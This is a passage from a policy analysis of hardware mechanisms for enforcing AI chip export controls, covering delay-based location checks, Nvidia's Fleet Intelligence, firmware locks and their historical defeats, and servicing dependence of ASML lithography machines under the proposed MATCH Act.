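Each server at a known position, or landmark, therefore shows that the chip is inside a circle. With several landmarks, the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Indirect cable routes and slow equipment make the circles larger. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the method would give a general, country-level location (Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*, 2025).

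Dorsey (2026) points out in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that an attacker can add delay but cannot remove it, so interference only widens the area in which the chip might be. A chip in Shanghai therefore cannot appear to be within 200 kilometres of a server in Singapore. Added delay could make it seem that a chip in Singapore might be anywhere within several thousand kilometres, which would look suspicious but would not prove anything.

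This protection depends on the private key staying in the chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify key extraction as the main security problem, because anyone who has the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Like CNAS, they doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced attacker. Location reports therefore lose credibility over time for the same reason as attestation, and need the same revocation data.

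They also need nearby landmarks. If the nearest one is 200 kilometres away, the fastest possible reply takes two milliseconds and gives a circle with a radius of 200 kilometres. If that server shuts down and the next is 3,000 kilometres away, the fastest possible reply takes 30 milliseconds and the radius grows to 3,000 kilometres. Distant landmarks in several directions can recover some of the lost precision. A government could run its own landmarks in case the vendor leaves, but the holder's country could still block traffic to them.

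Isolation is a bigger obstacle to location reports than to attestation. The staff of an isolated data centre could carry a nonce in and a signed report out on a storage device, much as Petrie proposed for licences. A report that takes an hour to come back can still be valid evidence of the chip's firmware, but it puts no useful limit on the chip's distance.

The last location report also goes out of date faster than the last attestation. Firmware may stay the same for months, but a cargo plane can carry a server from Singapore to China in several hours, so even a day-old report may not show where the chip is now.

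### What an authority can infer from silence

After a break, an authority may receive no reports from a chip, but the missing reports are informative as long as the reporting system still works. Fist told Reuters that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, "has no idea" which exported chips to investigate first. Location reports would let BIS separate chips that smugglers have very probably not moved from those that deserve a closer look, including chips that send no reports.

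The strength of that inference depends on how many undiverted chips also fail to report. Suppose a country has imported 10,000 chips, smugglers have diverted 100 of them, and diverted chips never report. On a given day, 2% of the other chips fail to report because of faults and maintenance, but only 0.1% fail to report for a whole month.

| | Diverted chips silent | Other chips silent | Share of silent chips that are diverted |
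|---|---|---|---|
| Silent for one day | 100 | 198 | 34% |
| Silent for 30 days | 100 | About 10 | 91% |
| All reporting has ended | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |

In normal operation, a month of silence is strong evidence of diversion. Once reporting ends for everyone, silence provides no evidence about any particular chip, and the authority returns to its initial estimate of 1%. A nationwide cut-off or the vendor's closure can have this effect. A seizure is easier to recognise, because one site goes silent while others keep reporting, and the owner has a strong incentive to report it.

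Other information can help distinguish the causes of silence. An outage usually affects other internet services in the area, and the chips start reporting again when it ends. An isolated site is silent from the day it opens, so an authority can register it in advance and arrange another form of evidence. Silence is most suspicious when a few chips at a site stop reporting while the rest continue, and the operator cannot account for the silent ones.

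A chip that reconnects can prove its current identity and firmware, but an ordinary attestation report does not show what it computed while disconnected. A holder could disconnect for a month, train a model and then return with a perfect report. Detecting this would require a trustworthy record of use on the chip itself, a kind of metering that Ansari rates as still requiring research. Otherwise the authority would have to rely on inspections, which require site access.

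### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence is the largest publicly known location-reporting system for AI chips that customers own. Nvidia described it in December 2025 as an optional service to help data-centre operators keep their GPUs running. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server, and the agent sends data to a cloud service.

The agent collects figures on power, temperature, memory, utilisation and network links, along with errors and software versions. According to Nvidia, the cloud service also runs an integrity check on each supported GPU every day or on request. The GPU signs its measurements, and the agent sends them to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a pass or a fail. If the attestation service closed, the agent could still collect evidence from the GPU, but the system would have no pass or fail result to display.

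The integrity check works only on Nvidia's two most recent generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older Hopper chips, which include the H100, but it doesn't attest them, so its evidence about those chips is only as reliable as the software on the customer's server.

Location reports also rely on Nvidia's infrastructure. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, the software would measure delays to servers run by Nvidia. An Nvidia official compared its accuracy to that of other internet-based location services. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes a separate system of "compute zones", in which customers assign machines to a data centre, state or country. These assignments are customers' own declarations, and testing them would require a delay measurement.

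The service covers 100,000 or more GPUs, fewer than the hundreds of thousands that Nvidia says it operates in its own cloud. Coverage should grow under the requirement for AI cloud companies outside the United States that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026. The announcement's passage on the requirement gives no starting date and no penalty for refusing. Nvidia says the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and that its own staff will continue to check customer sites after delivery.

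### What happens when a customer stops cooperating

The agent cannot enforce the requirement. It can read data from a GPU but cannot change how the GPU works, and a customer who installed it can remove it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* concluded that Nvidia could not switch off smuggled GPUs in China even if it found them through the service. Smugglers are also unlikely to enrol their chips.

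Nvidia's leverage is commercial. In early November 2026, it began requiring computing providers in Southeast Asia to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cited Bloomberg. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server supplier International Computer Concepts, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers in the region get approval for GPUs.

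This leverage works as long as the customer wants more chips, support or partner status. A cut-off removes it, because the government has already forbidden Nvidia to provide them. Someone who has seized chips never expected Nvidia's help, and a vendor that has closed has nothing left to offer. The pressure to keep reporting is therefore weakest after a break, when an authority would most want the reports.

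Investigators could still use past reports to establish which chips were at a site, what condition they were in and when they stopped reporting. The service keeps this data for 365 days by default, although customers can change the period. An authority would need its own copies to be sure of having the records after the vendor closes or a customer shortens the period.

Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that Google tracks the location of its own AI chips and others in its data centres. Google owns the buildings and runs the checks, so the tracking doesn't depend on a customer's cooperation. Its experience shows that the technology works at scale, but it is weak evidence of what would happen between a vendor and a hostile customer.

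### Intel's withdrawal of SGX

Intel has already retired an attestation service that other companies relied on. Its Software Guard Extensions (SGX), introduced in 2015, allow a program to run in a protected area of a processor's memory and prove this to a remote party with a signed statement. In the original scheme, that party had to send each statement to an Intel server, which checked whether it was valid.

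On 2 April 2025, Intel closed the service that checked its processors' older attestation statements. Processors could still produce these statements, but nobody else could check them. Intel had announced the date in advance and had offered server operators a replacement since 2018. With the replacement, operators download certificates and revocation lists from Intel, store them locally and check statements themselves. They still need fresh data from Intel, but a short interruption no longer stops every check. Owners of processors that did not support the replacement had no equivalent to move to.

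A feature that fails open can still stop someone from using a product, as happened with Ultra HD Blu-ray on PCs. The copy protection on these 4K film discs required PC player software to use SGX, which Intel later dropped from its consumer processors, starting with the 11th generation of its Core series. PCs with those processors otherwise worked normally, but they could not play the discs through the official software, even if the owner had a suitable drive and had paid for the film.

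The player program blocked playback, not the processor, because the program required the protection that SGX provided. AI chips could face a similar problem where customers use confidential computing, because a customer's software may release data or decryption keys only to a GPU that passes attestation. If the vendor's service closed, the GPU could still compute, but it would no longer receive that customer's work. A hostile holder running its own models would not be affected, since it can skip attestation.

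People with older Intel processors could keep watching their discs for a time. CyberLink, which makes the PowerDVD player, advised them to consider staying off Windows 11 and avoiding the latest drivers, because an update might remove SGX support from their PCs.

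## What happens to firmware locks when updates stop?

When updates stop, a firmware lock stays in force, but the chip keeps running the last release it installed. People continue to find flaws in that release and nobody fixes them, so the lock becomes easier to defeat over time.

No governance lock on an AI chip is known to have stopped receiving updates. The best evidence comes from PCs, film discs, game consoles and a limit Nvidia once placed on its consumer graphics cards.

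### How a chip refuses old firmware

A valid signature shows only that the vendor once approved a firmware file, and the vendor may have since found a serious flaw in it. Chips therefore also need rollback protection, which prevents a return to earlier releases. Petrie describes the usual method, a ratchet. The chip keeps a minimum version number in permanent memory, which can be raised but never lowered. At start-up, the chip checks that the signature is valid and that the version is no lower than the minimum.

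Suppose a chip will load only firmware version 5 or later. The vendor releases version 7, discovers a flaw in it and issues version 8, which raises the minimum to 8. Chips that install version 8 can no longer load version 7, but a chip that never installs it keeps its minimum of 5 and will still accept version 7. As Petrie points out, owners of chips last updated before a flawed release can exploit that release indefinitely.

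Scher and Thiergart call rollback protection critical to firmware-based rules that change over time. The H100 appears to have it. Petrie quotes Nvidia's product brief for one version of the chip, which describes a separate device that checks the firmware before the GPU starts and supports rollback protection and key revocation.

On chips already sold, somebody has to install the new firmware and raise the minimum allowed version. Petrie suggests that a government could compel owners to do this or make it a condition of easier approval for future purchases. The vendor could also make it a condition of the warranty. A break with the vendor weakens or removes all of these incentives, so a fleet may end up running a mix of firmware versions, some of which predate the governance feature.

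The ratchet can also hurt an honest owner. If the last release before a cut-off contains a bug, or a limit stricter than the rule required, the owner can't go back to the previous release.

### The expiry of Microsoft's 2011 certificates

Vendors often sign firmware with a key whose certificate has an expiry date. Once the certificate expires, the vendor usually can't sign anything new with that key, but devices continue to run what the vendor signed earlier. This has been happening with Windows PCs since June 2026.

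Secure Boot checks signatures when a PC starts. The PC's firmware checks the boot loader, the program that starts Windows, against its lists of trusted certificates and revoked software. According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025), all Windows PCs with Secure Boot originally had the same set of Microsoft certificates, issued in 2011.

| 2011 certificate | Expiry date | What Microsoft used it to sign |
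|---|---|---|
| Key enrolment | 24 June 2026 | Changes to the lists of trusted and revoked software |
| Third-party software | 27 June 2026 | Other companies' boot loaders and firmware drivers |
| Windows production | 19 October 2026 | The Windows boot loader |

Microsoft included replacement certificates in its updates from May 2025, although installing them could take additional steps. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), PCs without the new certificates still start normally, run programs, connect to networks and install ordinary Windows updates. But they can't receive new versions of the boot loader, new revocations or fixes for flaws in the early stages of start-up. Some third-party components may also fail to update.

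Secure Boot fails open when its certificates expire. It still checks signatures, but it can no longer receive updates that block signed software later found to be dangerous. An AI chip cut off from its vendor would be in a similar position, except that PC owners still get other security updates from Microsoft.

Most PCs that miss the Secure Boot certificate update can recover. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* (2025) explains that a PC can still receive the new certificates after the old ones expire, as long as it can start Windows and install updates. Unsupported versions of Windows do not get them. Some PCs also need new firmware, which the manufacturer may provide only during the support period. A short interruption in updates is therefore much less harmful than a permanent end to them.

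The change can stop a PC from starting if Windows already uses a boot loader signed under the new certificates and the owner resets the firmware to factory settings that include only the old ones. Secure Boot then blocks the boot loader, and the owner has to restore the missing certificate from a USB drive. A repaired AI server could have the same problem if a replacement part trusted only older keys.

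The connection that delivers updates also depends on certificates. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* warns that some certificates that PCs use to recognise its update servers will expire on 17 May and 19 June 2027. PCs without the replacements will stop receiving updates through Windows Update. Owners of supported versions can download the necessary file by hand, but unsupported versions will lose access. If an AI chip's update system worked the same way, lifting a long ban might not be enough to restore service, because somebody would first have to repair the connection.

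### Revocations that never arrive

A device keeps accepting a signed program with a known flaw until it receives an instruction to reject it. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* describes 11 old Microsoft-signed boot loaders that could let an attacker bypass Secure Boot. They put most PCs at risk, including those that had never used the products the loaders came from, because an attacker could supply a copy.

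ESET, a security company, reported the problem with the boot loaders on 16 February 2026, and Microsoft revoked them on 9 June, 113 days later. Only PCs that install the revocation are protected. The certificate for signing revocations expired 15 days after this one was issued, so a PC that never gets the replacement certificate can't receive later revocations.

Leaked signing keys are a bigger problem, because a thief can use them to sign new files. In 2022, criminals signed malware with two certificates stolen from Nvidia. Both had expired, but Windows still accepted them for drivers. A 2023 leak from the PC maker MSI included keys whose fingerprints were permanently set in the hardware of more than 100 products, so no update could make those products reject the keys.

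If an AI vendor's signing key leaked after the relationship broke down, chips that support revocation would still need an instruction to revoke the key. The vendor might not be allowed to send that instruction after a cut-off, and whoever held the chips after a seizure would have good reason not to install it.

### The update-or-stop dilemma

In practice, the CNAS rule that a chip must run current firmware or stop would mean giving each release an expiry date. If every release expired after 90 days, no working chip would have firmware more than 90 days old while the vendor was providing service. Even a holder who preferred to keep a flawed version would have to replace it. All working chips would therefore have recent security protections when the vendor relationship broke down.

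After the vendor relationship breaks down, though, the same rule disables the chips within 90 days unless they get a new release. Without the rule, they keep working, but their flaws go unfixed. Neither option suits every kind of break. Disabling the chips makes sense after a seizure, but not when the vendor has abandoned them. In a cut-off, a government might want to prevent new sales without shutting down data centres that are already running.

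The effect resembles licence expiry, with two differences. Renewal dates for individual licences can be spread out, but all chips running the same firmware release would stop on the same day. A late release or a failure in the vendor's signing system could therefore shut down an entire fleet, even if the existing firmware had no flaws. Also, each of Petrie's licences names one chip, whereas a firmware signature usually covers every chip of a model. Unless the vendor ties releases to particular chips, the rule would affect banned and permitted customers alike.

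A simple model shows what happens without the rule. Suppose that somebody finds a usable flaw in a given release once every T years on average, with the same chance at any time. The chance that nobody has found one t years after the break is:

**chance that the lock still holds = e<sup>−t/T</sup>**

If the average time to break a firmware lock, T, is three years, the chance that the lock still holds is 72% one year after updates stop, 37% after three years and 19% after five. If better-funded attackers reduce T to one year, the chances fall to 37%, 5% and less than 1%.

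If a new flaw appears every three years on average and each takes 113 days to patch, as in ESET's case, a firmware lock is open about 10% of the time. Once the vendor relationship breaks down and updates stop, the next flaw leaves the lock open permanently.

A chip's holder can still study it after the update rule has stopped it, and anyone who defeats the update check can restart the chip. The rule therefore delays a determined holder only until they defeat the check. That delay may still be valuable, because AI chips lose much of their competitive value as newer ones appear.

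### Limits fixed in silicon

A limit built into the circuitry avoids this dilemma because it doesn't depend on a firmware release that can expire. It also removes some of firmware's weak points. Petrie warns that sophisticated physical attacks could defeat a firmware-based lock at a single point of failure, so the 2025 design spreads its checks across thousands of blocks.

The disadvantage is that nobody can correct the limit. In October 2022, American export rules covered powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 for the Chinese market, a version of its A100 that exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. It later sold the H800, a similarly restricted version of the H100.

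A year later, the government replaced the link-speed test with thresholds based on processing performance, which covered both chips. The new rule stopped further sales but could not slow the chips already in China. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and released it in December 2024. Those chips still had the link-speed limit, although the government had already decided it was the wrong restriction.

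A fixed limit can't be lifted. If relations improve, the customer still has a slower chip, and the vendor can offer full speed only by selling them a different chip.

The root of trust has the same weakness, because its first instructions are also permanent. If they contain a flaw, even a vendor in daily contact with its customers may be unable to fix it, as console makers have found.

### Film discs with and without renewability

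Renewability is the vendor's ability to restore a lock after someone breaks it. DVD encryption had almost none. The first players went on sale in late 1996, and a program that unlocked the films became public in October 1999. The film industry could not replace the encryption without leaving existing players unable to play new discs, and it could do nothing about discs already sold. It sued people who distributed the program but never restored the protection.

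Blu-ray, which reached shops in 2006, was designed so that each new disc could carry revised key information that shuts out compromised players. Keys for unlocking films became public within months, and in 2007 the industry revoked the keys of a PC player program. Its users had to install an update to play new films. The revised discs reached shops that May, but the key that unlocked them was already public.

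The industry kept issuing new keys, and people kept breaking them. Being able to replace the keys gave the industry repeated chances to protect new films for a while, but it never restored protection to discs already sold.

Blu-ray players can also receive updates without a network connection. New discs carry the revised information, and people insert them to watch the films. An AI vendor could similarly make new drivers require current firmware. This would work only while the holder wanted the new drivers and the vendor still produced them. If a Blu-ray player's manufacturer closes, the player can still show old films but may reject new ones.

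### How long game consoles held

Game consoles are closer to AI chips, because most modern ones run only signed software and record a minimum firmware version. By contrast, Prado notes in *Breaking the console* that the Atari 2600 of 1977 had no way to check whether a cartridge was legitimate. Prado argues that consoles, medical devices and industrial systems face many of the same security problems, even if their likely attackers differ.

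The security on Microsoft's first Xbox, launched in November 2001, lasted less than a year. Part of the weakness was in permanent start-up code, so Microsoft could change new consoles but could not fully repair those already sold.

Microsoft released the Xbox 360, the successor to the original Xbox, in November 2005. When a software flaw emerged about a year later, Microsoft fixed it with an update and used the console's fuses to prevent owners from returning to the vulnerable version. Consoles without the update remained vulnerable. In 2011, a hardware weakness emerged that updates could not remove from most of the consoles already sold.

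The firmware lock on Sony's PlayStation 3 held for about four years. In January 2011, the keys Sony used to sign its software became public. Sony switched to new keys in a firmware update, which locked updated consoles again for a time. Consoles that stayed on older firmware continued to accept unauthorised software.

The Nintendo Switch, released in March 2017, uses an Nvidia processor. In April 2018, researchers disclosed a flaw in the processor's permanent start-up code. Nintendo was still selling and supporting the console, but it could not repair the affected units and could only correct the code in new ones.

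The Xbox One's lock did much better, holding for more than ten years after the console went on sale in 2013. A flaw that became public in 2024 gave owners only partial control, and Microsoft closed it with an update. Strong design is one explanation, but Microsoft also let owners run their own programs in a separate developer mode, which gave hobbyists less reason to attack the lock.

Console makers also use a mild version of the update-or-stop rule. A console with old firmware can usually still play the games its owner already has, but it can't connect to the maker's online service. Many owners install updates to keep playing with their friends, even if an old version would let them run unauthorised software. After relations break down, the chip vendor has no such service to withhold.

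### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia's own restriction on chip use was less successful. In February 2021, it launched the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum at about half speed. Nvidia wanted to leave more cards for gamers during a shortage. It said the driver, the firmware and the chip checked one another to prevent anyone from removing the limit.

About three weeks later, Nvidia published a test driver that removed the limit by mistake. It withdrew the driver, but copies had already spread, and cards already sold continued to accept it. Petrie describes this kind of problem with flawed releases, where the vendor's own signed software can defeat its lock and withdrawing the file doesn't make existing hardware reject it.

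From May 2021, Nvidia sold cards with a revised limiter. Mining programs recovered about 70% of full speed within a few months and all of it by May 2022. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and Nvidia removed the limiter from its drivers soon afterwards.

The limiter had to recognise one kind of computation without affecting others. Petrie expects licensing firmware to be simpler, because it only has to enable or disable the whole chip. The limiter is therefore better evidence about firmware that blocks certain AI work than about firmware that enforces operating licences.

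### The combined record

The table shows the time from first sale to the first major public defeat of each lock, so someone may have broken a lock privately before then.

| Lock | How long it held | Was the vendor still in contact? | Did it recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVD encryption | 3 years | No channel for repairing players or discs | No |
| Blu-ray encryption | Less than 1 year | Yes, through new discs and player updates | Repeatedly, but only for new discs |
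| Xbox | Less than 1 year | Only with consoles that went online | Not fully in consoles already sold |
| Xbox 360 | 1 year; hardware flaw after nearly 6 | Yes | From the software flaw, but not from the hardware flaw in most existing consoles |
| PlayStation 3 | 4 years | Yes | For a time, on updated consoles |
| Xbox One | More than 10 years | Yes | Yes, from the 2024 flaw |
| Nintendo Switch | 1 year | Yes | Only in new consoles |
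| Mining limiter, original | 3 weeks | Yes | Only in new cards |
| Mining limiter, revised | 1 year until full defeat | Yes | No |

The median is about one year. This is only a rough guide, because it comes from well-known cases rather than a random sample. It may also be too pessimistic for a chip that has been in use for several years before updates stop, because the vendor will already have fixed some of its easiest flaws.

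The evidence about recovery is stronger. Every vendor that restored protection to products already sold did so through an update, and none fully repaired a flaw in permanent code or circuitry. If updates had stopped, the software flaws that Microsoft and Sony fixed would also have remained open.

### Fewer owners with larger budgets

Locks on AI chips differ most from consumer locks in who attacks them. Millions of people own consoles, and a flaw found by one person can become a download that all of them can use. AI chips have far fewer owners, and few hobbyists will risk damaging a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars. Fewer people will therefore look for flaws, but some of them may work for governments.

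The blogger struct (2024), in a discussion of the CNAS report, expects state attackers to extract a chip's firmware and search it for flaws. They may also try to steal the source code or break into the computers of the engineers who wrote it. The blogger also cites a counterexample from the report, the iPhone's Secure Enclave, a protected processor that has largely withstood attacks even though the phones are valuable targets.

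The value of AI chips also changes which attacks are worthwhile. Petrie gives priority to cheap attacks that work on thousands of chips, because many attackers would find delicate work on each chip too difficult. That priority suits a console, since nobody would spend $1,000 to unlock a $400 machine. But for someone with 10,000 AI chips worth $25,000 each, spending $10 million on research and another $1,000 per chip would cost $20 million, or 8% of the chips' value, which a state might readily pay.

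CNAS distinguishes between settings where attackers are minimally, covertly or openly adversarial. A company that hopes to regain the vendor's support after a cut-off may avoid attacks that leave marks on its chips. Someone who has seized chips can attack them openly and destroy some in the process. Console makers have sued sellers of unlocking tools, but lawsuits would have little effect on a foreign government.

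CNAS recommends finding flaws before attackers do by paying outside researchers to report them and offering a public prize for vulnerabilities in current AI chips. After a partial break, publishing a flaw lets customers who still receive updates protect themselves, but it also reveals a weakness that will stay unpatched to anyone holding chips that no longer receive them.

Console hackers usually announce their successes, so the manufacturer learns what to fix. A government that unlocked seized AI chips would probably keep quiet, so the vendor might leave the same flaw unpatched in chips it still supports.

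## What happens to chipmaking machines when the maker's service stops?

Chipmaking machines usually keep running when the maker's service stops, but they gradually lose precision and use up parts that few companies can supply. Experts disagree about how soon this would halt production. In the two best-known cases, a plant that was just starting up stopped work within months, while an established one went on to make more advanced chips.

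Chipmaking machines are so hard to maintain that customers depend on the maker, and governments have begun to use that dependence as a control. The effect is similar to that of an operating licence, although nobody designed it as one and the machines have no licence that expires when service ends.

### What servicing involves

A lithography machine projects the pattern of a chip's circuits onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. Each wafer goes through the machine many times, and each new layer has to line up with the one below to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). ASML leads the market for the two most advanced types, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Immersion machines keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets them print finer detail. EUV machines print even finer detail, and only ASML makes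 them.

When a chipmaking machine drifts slightly out of alignment, fewer of the chips on each wafer work, so engineers have to recalibrate it regularly. *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), from the Chinese chip-industry outlet 芯智讯, reports that core modules such as the light source, the lens and the stage that holds the wafer need new parts at set intervals. The software also has to change when the factory adjusts its manufacturing process. Chinese chip factories can do everyday maintenance, but they still rely heavily on ASML to calibrate core modules, trace difficult faults and repair or replace major parts.

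Chipmaking machines need continuous servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article from a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' fabs. Their jobs include replacing worn-out lasers, which produce the machines' light.

ASML also monitors some machines remotely, which gives it evidence of where they are. In 2026, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company that officials believed an EUV machine might be operating in China, where the Netherlands forbids ASML to sell them. ASML denied it (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). In an internal briefing, ASML counted 314 EUV machines in use and 26 retired, none of them in China, according to *U.S. Officials Tell ASML They Fear an EUV Lithography Machine Is in China*,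 from the news aggregator Particle.news. ASML also argued in the briefing that nobody could move or repair one without its specialised help. If ASML stopped servicing a machine, it would probably lose evidence of the machine's location too.

### Worn parts and expired licences

A machine that depends on a part with a fixed life stops when the part wears out and can't be replaced, much as a chip stops when its operating licence expires and isn't renewed. If the parts' ages are evenly spread when service stops, the share of machines still running after time t is 1 − t/L, where L is the life of the part. This is the same formula as for licences.

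Engineers can move a part from one machine to another, whereas each of Petrie's licences works on only one chip. By early 2026, Chinese fabs had imported about 343 ASML immersion machines, according to an estimate cited by 芯智讯. Suppose each machine needs a part that lasts for one year of use, and the fabs have no spares and no other supplier. If the installed parts have half a year left on average, the fabs could move them around to keep about 171 machines running for one year, or 86 for two. They would probably choose the machines that make their most valuable chips.

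Stockpiled spare parts add time in the same way as unused licences. One spare for every machine would add a year. Real machines have many parts with limited lives, so the part that ran out first would determine how long the machines could keep running.

Replacement parts can also come from other suppliers, whereas only the holder of the signing key can issue a licence. ChinaTalk suggests that the Chinese company Beijing RSLaser could supply light sources, and reports that unauthorised suppliers often make parts from leaked designs. Dependence on service is therefore likely to weaken gradually as substitutes improve. No single flaw would free every machine at once, as one can with a firmware lock.

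### Fujian Jinhua

Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese company, was preparing to mass-produce DRAM, the working memory in computers, at a new plant costing more than $5 billion. On 29 October 2018, the US Commerce Department announced it was adding Jinhua to its Entity List, which bars companies from supplying listed firms with American goods, software or technology without a licence. Engineers from American equipment makers soon left the plant. The Taiwanese chipmaker UMC, which was developing Jinhua's manufacturing process, also suspended its work. Press reports in early 2019 said that Jinhua would stop production that March.

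Jinhua eventually produced memory. By late 2024, the trade press listed it among Chinese companies selling DDR4, an older type of DRAM, at low prices. Earlier that year, an American judge had acquitted it of stealing trade secrets from the US memory maker Micron, but it remained on the Entity List.

The case shows how vulnerable a plant is while its machines are still being set up, when it has neither a working process nor experienced staff. Jinhua also lost its development partner and access to new equipment at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the loss of servicing.

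### YMTC

On 7 October 2022, the United States tightened its rules to stop American companies and citizens from supporting Chinese plants that made the most advanced flash memory, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) was already making flash memory at the time. Within about a week, the American toolmakers Lam Research and KLA had begun withdrawing their staff from YMTC. The United States added the company to the Entity List that December, and press reports the next month described job cuts.

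But YMTC kept making chips and improved them. Flash makers stack memory cells in layers, so the number of layers is a rough measure of progress. YMTC's best chip at the time of the cut-off had 232. In early 2025, TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found a newer YMTC chip with about 270 working layers in a drive already on sale.

Unlike Jinhua, YMTC had trained staff and a working process, and it could replace some American machines with Chinese ones. ASML and Tokyo Electron could also keep servicing their own machines there. The American companies mainly supplied machines for deposition, etching and inspection. YMTC's recovery is therefore good evidence that a working fab can survive losing some of its suppliers, but weak evidence about whether it could survive losing ASML. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition technology is at or near the level needed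 for advanced chips, but that Chinese lithography is not.

### The reported off switch in Taiwan

In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that ASML could remotely disable the EUV machines at Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) if China invaded Taiwan. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. According to the version in the Bangkok Post, two people said American officials had raised concerns about an invasion. Two others said ASML had reassured the Dutch government that it could shut the machines down. They also said the Netherlands had run simulations to assess the risk.

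All four people spoke anonymously, and ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. No use of the shut-off has become public. The report gives few technical details beyond linking the shut-off to the regular servicing and updates the machines need.

An off command only works if it reaches the machine, a weakness Petrie also identified in AI chips. An invader might block the command by first cutting the plant's outside connections, unless the machines also stop when they lose contact. Bloomberg's account doesn't mention such a feature. ASML or TSMC would probably have to send the command before or during the attack.

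Even if the command failed, the invader would still need ASML's help. Bloomberg's sources said EUV machines need so much upkeep that they quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. TSMC's engineers could delay the breakdown if they cooperated with the invader, because ASML lets some customers do part of the routine maintenance themselves. TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, had told CNN that an invasion would leave its factory "non-operable".

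The report covers only EUV machines. Nothing comparable is public about the immersion machines in China, so the American proposals to restrict those machines rely on withdrawing service.

### The MATCH Act

American toolmakers may not service equipment in China's advanced fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron may. The United States has sought for years to extend the restriction to foreign companies. In April 2024, the Biden administration was reportedly urging the Netherlands to order its companies to stop servicing sensitive machines they had already sold to China (Fortune, 2024).

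Members of Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026 to close the gap. It would require the US government to press allied governments to adopt matching controls, and to impose US controls on their countries' companies if those governments did not act in time. The two main texts are the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) and the U.S. House of Representatives' revised version, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which dates from the month the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill.

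Both define servicing broadly, and in the same terms, as in-person or remote work that includes installation, calibration, repair, testing, diagnosis, software and firmware updates, and adjustments to the manufacturing process. Training, technical assistance and passing on good maintenance practice also count. Under either definition, an ASML engineer who explained a fault by video call would be servicing the machine.

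The definition does not list supplying spare parts, but both texts control exports of components. The House text also requires the government to consider whether parts such as DUV light sources, optics and lasers are "key chokepoint" equipment. ChinaTalk says it is still unclear whether independent laser suppliers could keep delivering to Chinese fabs, and expects this to depend on enforcement.

The two versions differ most in how much time they give allies and how they treat requests to service machines:

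| | Senate bill | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to adopt matching controls | 150 days, with one extension of up to 90 | 240 days, with one extension of up to 60 |
| Servicing at covered facilities | Needs a licence, which the government would normally refuse | Needs a licence, with no clear policy of refusal |
| Facilities covered because of what they make | Chinese-owned plants making advanced chips | Plants in China making advanced chips, except existing foreign-owned ones |
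| Companies covered | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong, Huawei and their affiliates | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, if already under certain American controls on 1 January 2026 |
| Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment | Covered | Covered |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

SMIC is China's largest contract chipmaker, and CXMT is its leading DRAM maker. Both texts also apply to other "countries of concern", including Russia, Iran and North Korea. Outside the named facilities, they would require licences to service the most important equipment anywhere in those countries, again except at existing foreign-owned plants. The Senate version expressly includes all immersion machines in this equipment.

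The House and Senate versions treat licences differently in ways that matter in practice, although ChinaTalk describes the two as identical in substance. The House text creates a presumption against new exports but only requires a licence for servicing. Under one of its reporting clauses, officials should review servicing requests "under the same standard", but it is unclear which standard that is. The compromise Faisal described, in which ASML would have to ask for American permission, is closer to the House approach.

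If an ally missed the deadline, the US Commerce Department would have to extend its rules to that country's equipment. Both texts define the reach of American law to include foreign-made items with any amount of controlled American content. ASML's machines contain American technology, so the company could not avoid the rules just by servicing the machines from the Netherlands.

The deadline also gives Chinese fabs time to prepare. Both versions require officials who seek an extension to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), CXMT and YMTC have already stored enough ASML machines for three years of expansion. The fabs could also take spare parts from the extra machines.

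### The Dutch objection

The Dutch government argues that each country should decide its own export controls. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reported that the government told Politico the bill's reach over ASML was unacceptable between partners. On 26 November, the foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the United States was not the boss of Veldhoven, the town where ASML is based. He also objected that Washington wanted allies to restrict equipment while still allowing exports of high-performance AI chips to China.

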